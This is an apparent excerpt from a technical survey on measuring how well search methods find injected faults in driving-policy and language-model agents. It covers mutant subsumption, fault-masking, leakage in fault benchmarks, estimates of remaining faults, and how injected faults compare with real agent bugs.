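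| Test | Wet, above 40 | Wet, above 50 | Wet, above 60 | Cyclist | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wet junction at 65 km/h | Killed | Killed | Killed | | |
| 2. Wet junction at 55 km/h | Killed | Killed | | | |
| 3. Turn beside a cyclist | | | | Killed | |
| 4. Sharp bend | | | | | Killed |

One mutant subsumes another if at least one test kills the first and every such test also kills the second. The 60 km/h mutant subsumes the other two wet-road mutants, because any wet junction fast enough to expose it also exposes them. The 60 km/h, cyclist and bend mutants form a minimal set, meaning that any tests that kill all three also kill every other killable mutant, and no smaller set guarantees this.

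Suppose one search finds tests 1 and 2 and another finds tests 3 and 4. The first search has the higher ordinary mutation score, three out of five against two, because that score counts one problem three times. On the minimal set, the first search scores lower, with one out of three against two.

In ordinary software, most mutants can be redundant. Garg, Ojdanic and colleagues (2021), in *Cerebro*, work through 11 mutants of a function that returns the largest of three numbers. Two are equivalent to the original, and tests that kill a particular three of the other nine also kill the remaining six. A mutant that can be killed subsumes another if every test that kills the first also kills the second. In the C programs they studied, only about 10% of mutants were subsuming, meaning that no other mutant subsumed them except those killed by exactly the same tests.

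Papadakis, Henard and colleagues (2016), in *Threats to the validity of mutation-based test assessment*, studied how redundant mutants affect comparisons of test methods. They estimated a more than 60% chance that these mutants would compromise an arbitrary experiment's conclusions, and judged 68% of the recent papers they examined to be vulnerable. *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin* (2018) quotes their warning about such mutants "artificially inflating the apparent ability of a test technique to detect faults".

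These figures come from ordinary programs, but training faults in agents could easily be as redundant. If the eight faulty landers that tip over on steep slopes all failed on the same slopes and nowhere else, a minimal set would keep only one of them.

Nobody can work out true subsumption in general, because it depends on every possible input. Papadakis and colleagues approximated it with a pool of tests. Their procedure removes the mutants that no test kills and reduces each group of mutants killed by exactly the same tests to one. It then repeatedly keeps the mutant that subsumes the most others and removes the ones it subsumes. Garg and colleagues instead trained a model to predict subsuming mutants from the surrounding code. Of the mutants it picked, 85% were subsuming, but it found only a third of all the subsuming mutants. Their method also needs code to read, which a trained policy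 doesn't have.

With a small pool, the procedure can also discard faults that are plainly different. If the pool's only fast drive on a wet road also passes a cyclist, every test that kills the 60 km/h mutant kills the cyclist mutant as well, so the cyclist fault looks redundant. This is more likely with agents than with ordinary functions, because one run can pass through many situations. Builders therefore need a large and varied pool, and should check by hand any fault the procedure marks for removal.

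Putting several faults into one agent reverses the choice of which wet-road faults to keep. If the agent has all three, the 40 km/h fault is enough to cause every wet-road crash, so removing either of the others changes nothing. The builders should keep the 40 km/h fault or give the three faults separate speed ranges. As a simple rule, every fault in this design needs at least one failure that goes away when the builders remove that fault alone.

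### The missing experiment

A search of one preprint archive found no study that plants several faults in one acting agent and scores diversity-seeking search methods by how many of those faults they find. The archive search covered papers on trained policies only from 2024 onwards and on language-model agents only from June 2025, so it was not exhaustive.

Some studies come close to counting how many of an agent's known faults a search finds. Mazouni and colleagues compared diversity-seeking searches on trained policies, but without a list of faults. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses quality-diversity search, but judges each test by how several policies handle it. This identifies tests that are hard for policies in general, rather than all the faults in one policy. *AgentXploit* (2026) uses 72 known, real vulnerabilities in 12 agent software projects. An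 automated auditor gets the source code without a description of the vulnerability and has to find and carry out a working attack. But each vulnerability is a separate task, as in the one-fault-per-copy design.

The missing experiment could start with a driving policy that rarely crashes. The builders would use wrappers to add eight faults, each with its own region of states. Two faults would trigger at each of four rates: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Excluding faults that trigger more often than 1 in 100 limits masking. The builders can set the rates by making each fault depend on randomly drawn conditions. For example, if rain, a parked van and a cyclist each appear independently in one drive out of ten, a fault that needs all three and then always causes a crash has a trigger rate of 1 in 1,000.

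In each pair of faults, one should produce crashes that look like those of another fault, and the second should produce crashes unlike any others. A search that looks for new behaviour may easily find the second kind and miss the first. If every fault produced distinctive crashes, the benchmark would favour such searches.

The comparison would include random testing, MDPFuzz, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search. It should also include a version of MAP-Elites that keeps the low-reward starting situations but drops the grid. Without that version, if MAP-Elites did best, researchers couldn't tell whether the variety or the search for low reward was responsible. They would tune every search on other agents with other faults, then run each one 20 times with different seeds, recording runs and hours.

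Random testing would find about 5.5 of the eight faults in 10,000 drives, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 between seeds. If the other searches vary as much, 20 seeds each would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.7 faults. These runs would rank the searches for one agent only, so the researchers would repeat the comparison on perhaps ten agents with different sets of faults. They would also run every search on copies that each contain a single fault, to distinguish faults that are hard to find from faults that a search misses only because other faults are present.

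The main result would be the discovery rate at a budget fixed in advance, along with the curve, the censored times and the rates for rare faults. The researchers could also count failing grid cells and trajectory clusters in the same runs. If MAP-Elites filled twice as many failing cells as random testing but found no more faults, the cell count would be a poor guide to distinct faults, at least for that agent. If cell counts and fault counts ranked the searches the same way on all ten agents, people without a list of faults would have better grounds for using cell counts.

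A version for language-model agents would inject faults by editing rules and tools, with each edit affecting different requests. Each conversation costs much more than a simulated drive, so the faults would have to trigger more often. Even if a fault triggered in 1 in 1,000 conversations, a random search of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time. Researchers could save money on attribution by running repeated removal tests on only one failure per fault, but they would then have to estimate the number of duplicates from a sample. In one mode, *AgentXploit* gives the auditor a description of the vulnerability and requires only a working attack. A similar test here would help show whether a search missed a fault because it never looked in the right place or because it couldn't cause a failure there.

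## Whether injected faults predict success on real ones

People run injected-fault benchmarks because they want a search that finds real faults, meaning those introduced by accident during development or training. They assume that a search that finds more injected faults will also find more real ones.

Injected faults can predict how searches will rank on real faults without resembling real faults or being equally hard to find. For example, if every search found real faults at half the rate at which it finds injected ones, the ranking would stay the same.

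The assumption can also fail when both of the other claims are true. Suppose search A finds 90% of faults that involve weather and 20% of faults that involve other traffic, while search B finds 60% of each, whether the faults are injected or real. The builders plant eight weather faults and two traffic faults, but the real agent has two weather faults and eight traffic faults.

| Search | Expected finds, 10 injected faults | Expected finds, 10 real faults |
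|---|---|---|
| A | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| B | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Method A wins on the benchmark but loses on the real agent only because the benchmark's builders planted too many weather faults. The builders can reduce the risk of such a misleading result by reporting a separate discovery rate for each kind of fault, so that users can weight the rates by how common they expect each kind to be.

### Evidence from ordinary software

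Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault they prepared two sets of the developers' tests, which differed only in one test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the set with that test should also detect more mutants, and it did for 73% of the faults.

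Part of this effect comes from coverage, because a test that runs new code kills mutants there whether or not the code has a real fault. In the 258 comparisons where the extra test ran no new statements, it killed extra mutants 59% of the time, averaging only about two.

For the other 95 faults, the extra test killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that stronger versions of existing operators would help with 25 of these and new operators with seven. They saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63. In 37 of those, the programmer had to rework a wrong algorithm, which no one-line change can imitate.

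They also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 182 of 194 real faults, the suites that detected the fault killed significantly more mutants than the suites that missed it, even when the count included only mutants in code that both suites ran.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that this analysis did not control for the number of tests. A suite of 1,000 tests will usually kill more mutants and find more real faults than a suite of ten, so the two results would rise together even if mutants were poor substitutes for real faults. They used 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from C programs, and drew 10,000 random suites for each comparison. Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the suites varied in size, but the correlations fell to between about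 0.05 and 0.20 when the suites were all the same size.

But among suites of equal size, those in the top tenth by mutation score were more likely than average to detect a real fault, by 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. These averages appear to leave out the faults with no significant improvement, which were 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults. So choosing the best-scoring suite can be worthwhile, even though small differences in score predict little.

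Papadakis and colleagues blame the weak correlations on irrelevant mutants. They compared the tests that kill each mutant with the tests that detect the real fault, using the Ochiai coefficient:

similarity = tests that detect both ÷ √(tests that kill the mutant × tests that detect the fault)

If four tests kill the mutant, nine detect the fault and three do both, the similarity is 3 ÷ √36, or 0.5. Only about 1% of mutants scored above 0.5, but for half of the faults, the closest mutant scored at least 0.9. A good stand-in usually existed, but mutants unrelated to the fault obscured its effect on the overall score.

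The objection about size also applies to searches for agent failures. On the robot-walking task, Kang and colleagues' fastest method ran nearly 50 times as many tests as the slowest. A faster search tends to find more injected faults and more real ones because it runs more tests. That speed is useful, but users could measure it directly by timing the search. To show that injected faults measure anything besides speed, researchers would also have to compare the searches over equal numbers of tests.

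The evidence is mixed on whether injected faults are as hard to detect as real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants made by operators were similar to real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. However, according to Just and colleagues, only one program in that study had real faults, and a later study of the same program with another mutation tool found a weak correlation.

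By contrast, the bugs that LAVA automatically inserts into C programs seem easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* found that fuzzers could find LAVA's bugs with simple techniques, such as splitting a comparison into smaller steps. If a bug appears only when four bytes match a fixed value, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that can check each byte separately needs at most 1,024 tries. With similar computing effort, the same fuzzers failed to rediscover the real bugs reported in earlier work. Updates to LAVA have made its bugs harder to find, but the bugs still differ significantly from real ones.

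### Estimating how many real faults remain

Mills's estimate of the number of native faults is right only if a search finds native faults as easily as planted ones. Suppose a search finds 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80%, along with 12 native ones. The estimate is 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15. But if the search finds native faults at half the rate of planted ones, it has found only 40% of them, and the true number is 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30.

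| Native faults found, relative to planted ones | Share of native faults found | Native faults in all | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same rate | 80% | 15 | 3 |
| At half the rate | 40% | 30 | 18 |
| At a quarter of the rate | 20% | 60 | 48 |

All three rows fit the same observations, so the builders couldn't tell from the search's results that they had assumed the wrong rate. This error matters much more when estimating how many faults remain than when ranking searches. If two searches both find native faults at half the rate of injected ones, the better search still ranks first, but anyone who judges the agent safe based on an estimate of three remaining faults has made a serious mistake.

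A second, independent search can provide a check. Suppose the first search found 12 native faults and the second finds ten, including four of those 12. The first search therefore found 40% of the second search's faults. If it found the same share of all the native faults, there are 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 of them. This estimate doesn't use the planted faults. It is likely to be too low, though, because both searches tend to find the easy faults, which makes their results overlap too much. Someone also has to decide which native failures share a fault, without an injection record to help.

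### What counts as a real fault in a trained model

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, argue that the two assumptions behind mutation testing, the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect, are hard even to state for a trained model. The "programmer" is largely a training algorithm that adjusts weights by a fixed procedure. It wouldn't duplicate a layer or change an activation function partway through training, so operators that do this to a trained network don't imitate realistic mistakes. It is also unclear what correct program the model should be close to. Developers don't want a model that fits its training data perfectly, and even one with perfect test results may not behave as intended.

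The coupling effect links simple faults to complex ones, but in a trained model it is hard to tell which faults are simple. Training twice on the same data can produce quite different networks even without a fault, while adding noise to a few pixels may have no effect. Some important faults are also spread across the data. If a company collects a biased set of examples, each example may be correct by itself, so changing a few labels doesn't reproduce the problem.

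These objections are weaker for the parts of a language-model agent that people write, such as its instructions, tool list and permissions. A developer can easily delete a rule by mistake. But the effect of that edit still depends on the model, so a one-line change may do nothing or affect every conversation.

Researchers could settle some of this by comparing injected faults with a good collection of real ones, if they had one. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five collections and found 305 faults suitable for analysis. They counted a fault as realistic if the faulty code, the fix and the training data all matched the original report, and the data was realistic. Only 47 (15.4%) qualified.

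A fault in a benchmark can differ greatly from the real fault it is based on. In one case, a developer had asked on the forum Stack Overflow why a network trained on toxicity data never predicted negative values. The network's last layer was turning them into zeros. The benchmark's builders trained the network on a list of target values from the question, arranged into eight columns, instead of the toxicity data, so it no longer learned its original task.

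Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 faults, after dropping the conditions about data for one collection, which contains mismatches in array shape. They reproduced 49, of which 29 came from the array collection, where the faulty program stops with an error. Of the 20 from the other four collections, 17 behaved consistently over 20 runs.

DeepCrime's operators could fully reproduce 20% of the 305 faults. The share rises to 43% if we exclude the array collection and a collection written for a framework that DeepCrime doesn't support. The faults are also harder to reproduce because 38% of them involved more than one change, while existing tools usually make one change at a time.

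A study that finds mutants similar to "real" faults from these collections may have compared two kinds of artificial fault. The collections also provide little evidence about agents, since about three quarters of their faults come from classification tasks. μPRL's operators are closer to agent defects because they come from mistakes in reinforcement-learning programs, but that doesn't show that the faults they inject are as hard to find as real ones or would give the same ranking of searches.

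A fault's difficulty also depends on the system that contains it. Jahangirova and colleagues cite a study in which automatic repair tools did better on real faults than on mutants, because the mutants were in more complex models trained on larger datasets. Similarly, the best method's discovery rate fell by almost half from SpotCheck to photographs, although all the scored faults were planted. Builders should therefore inject faults into agents about as complex as the ones users want to test.

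### Detecting the injection instead of the fault

A method can score well by detecting traces of how the builders made a fault, which is called leakage. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found leakage in their own data in *CatchBench*. CatchBench tests auditors, which inspect an agent's configuration or the record of a run and try to locate what is wrong. A benchmark for searches, which look for situations that make an agent fail, can have the same problem.

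One CatchBench task is to spot capabilities that an agent has but doesn't need. The data consists of 1,187 configurations from six sources. In one source, the capability the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule based only on position found all 510 unnecessary capabilities there with no false alarms. A single score for all six sources would have hidden this.

The researchers also injected faults into records of real runs, where each step links to the earlier steps it depends on. They redirected some links to an outdated version of a file and deleted others. These edits broke a pattern that held in every clean record, so a baseline that checked only for that pattern found the injections perfectly.

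Zhao and colleagues require an injected fault to pass five tests before its results count as evidence:

1. It corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
2. A baseline that looks only for signs of the injection can't find it easily.
3. Runs with the fault and clean runs have similar overall statistics.
4. The labels don't come from any of the detectors under test.
5. People confirm that it is a real fault.

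The edited links failed the second test. The researchers then made a new version by changing a value in the record and rebuilding the links from the result, which removed the telltale pattern. This version passed the fourth test, but the first three were inconclusive and nobody had yet done the human validation. With the stricter method, they could also inject one of the faults, an outdated value, at only 16 points, in 6 of 660 runs. They kept both sets for studying how detectors work but did not count either as evidence.

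*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports that the bugs in LAVA-M, a popular set of programs with bugs injected by LAVA, follow a simple pattern, and that relatively simple techniques can find all of them. A fuzzer's designers could add such a technique and improve its score on LAVA-M without making it much better at finding other bugs.

Builders of an agent benchmark could check for leakage with a sham fault. This is a wrapper that activates in some region but passes on the policy's own action, so the car drives exactly as before. If a search concentrates on that region more than it did without the wrapper, it is probably responding to a trace of the wrapper, such as a slight delay or an extra branch in the code.

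A sham fault wouldn't reveal every shortcut. For example, a search might look for places where a tiny change in the situation causes a large change in the agent's action. This would work well on overrides, because they have sharp boundaries, but perhaps badly on learned faults. The builders would have to include some learned faults to find out. When a language model writes faulty instructions for an agent, the model's style could also reveal the fault to any search that reads them. Having the same model rewrite the healthy agent's instructions would remove most of that clue.

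### Real agent bugs that the operators leave out

*When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,268 bug reports and code fixes for language-model agents. The table compares its results with the operators in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, *AgentAssay* and Yadav's experiment. The matches in the last column are rough.

| Kind of bug | Stack Overflow | GitHub | Closest existing operator |
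|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: a missing or wrong step or condition | 22.6% | 30.2% | Remove or redirect a handoff |
| Library: faulty or conflicting software | 18.8% | 16.7% | None |
| Configuration: a wrong setting | 18.1% | 16.7% | Cut the conversation history; change a permission |
| Argument: input that an interface doesn't accept | 11.2% | 6.0% | Rename a tool's parameter |
| Prompt: missing or wrong instructions | 6.3% | 5.6% | Delete an instruction |
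| Model: a task the model can't do | 5.9% | 2.3% | Use a weaker model |
| Reference: a wrong or outdated module | 5.4% | 6.0% | None |
| Parsing: code that misreads the model's output | 3.6% | 0.5% | None |
| Resources: too little memory or credit | 3.6% | 4.2% | None |
| Initialisation: a wrong starting value or setup | 2.6% | 10.7% | None |
| Availability: a service that is down | 1.8% | 0.9% | Make a tool return an error |

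Some of these gaps don't matter much. A missing module usually stops the program as soon as someone starts it, so nobody needs a search to find it. Crashes were the most common effect overall, accounting for 61% of the Stack Overflow bugs and 47% of the GitHub ones.

The gap in injected logic bugs is more serious. Of the GitHub bugs, 34% came from control logic that was present but wrong, such as a condition that checks the wrong variable. Most mutation operators for agents edit an agent's declared parts (its instructions, tools, permissions and handoffs) but not the code that connects them. The old operators for ordinary programs, which swap a comparison or delete a statement, could fill much of this gap.

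Initialisation bugs could also make good injected faults. For example, a developer might create the agent's memory inside the loop that handles each message, so the agent forgets the conversation every time the customer writes. A test with only one message could not reveal this. Some tests can also miss a parsing bug, if the code misreads only replies that contain a certain symbol or an unusually long list.

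Permissions show the opposite mismatch. Of the 1,084 mutants in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, 252 (23%) relax or remove a restriction. None of the eleven kinds of bug in the table is specifically about permissions, although some permission mistakes may count as configuration bugs. The operators may still be realistic, because a missing restriction causes no crash, and an agent may work for months before anyone asks it to do something forbidden. Developers can't report bugs they haven't noticed, and those are the bugs a search is most useful for finding. Benchmark builders should therefore not copy the table's percentages directly.

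Faults of the same realistic kind can also differ in how hard they are to find. Deleting a rule that every customer needs and deleting one that applies on a single public holiday are the same kind of edit, but the first fault is triggered far more often. Yadav based seven injected defects on documented kinds of failure, but used only one example of each for the airline agent and warns that the results may not hold for other examples of the same kind.

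### Testing the ranking directly

Researchers could test whether success on injected faults predicts success on real ones by running the same searches on both. Bures, Herout and Ahmed (2020), in *Open-source Defect Injection Benchmark Testbed for the Evaluation of Testing*, suggest combining the two kinds. Past bugs are real, but there are few of them and they may reflect one project's history. Testbed builders can make an almost unlimited number of mutants. Hand-made defects can imitate a misunderstood requirement, but it is hard to prove that a developer would make them.

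For language-model agents, researchers could collect bugs that developers have already fixed and undo the fixes, as Hazimeh and colleagues did for ordinary programs. They would keep only bugs that still cause failures in the current agent, then inject a separate set of faults into other copies of the agent. They would give each search the same budget on both sets and compare how the searches rank on each. They should choose the real bugs before running any search, because bugs found by earlier searches would favour similar searches.

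Comparing only a few searches would not be enough. If the rankings on injected and real faults were unrelated, three searches would still finish in the same order one time in six, and five searches one time in 120. Even with five, two searches of nearly equal ability could easily swap places by chance, so the researchers should look mainly at whether large differences on injected faults reappear on real ones. They would also need to test several agents, because agreement on one airline assistant could depend on the particular bugs its developers made.
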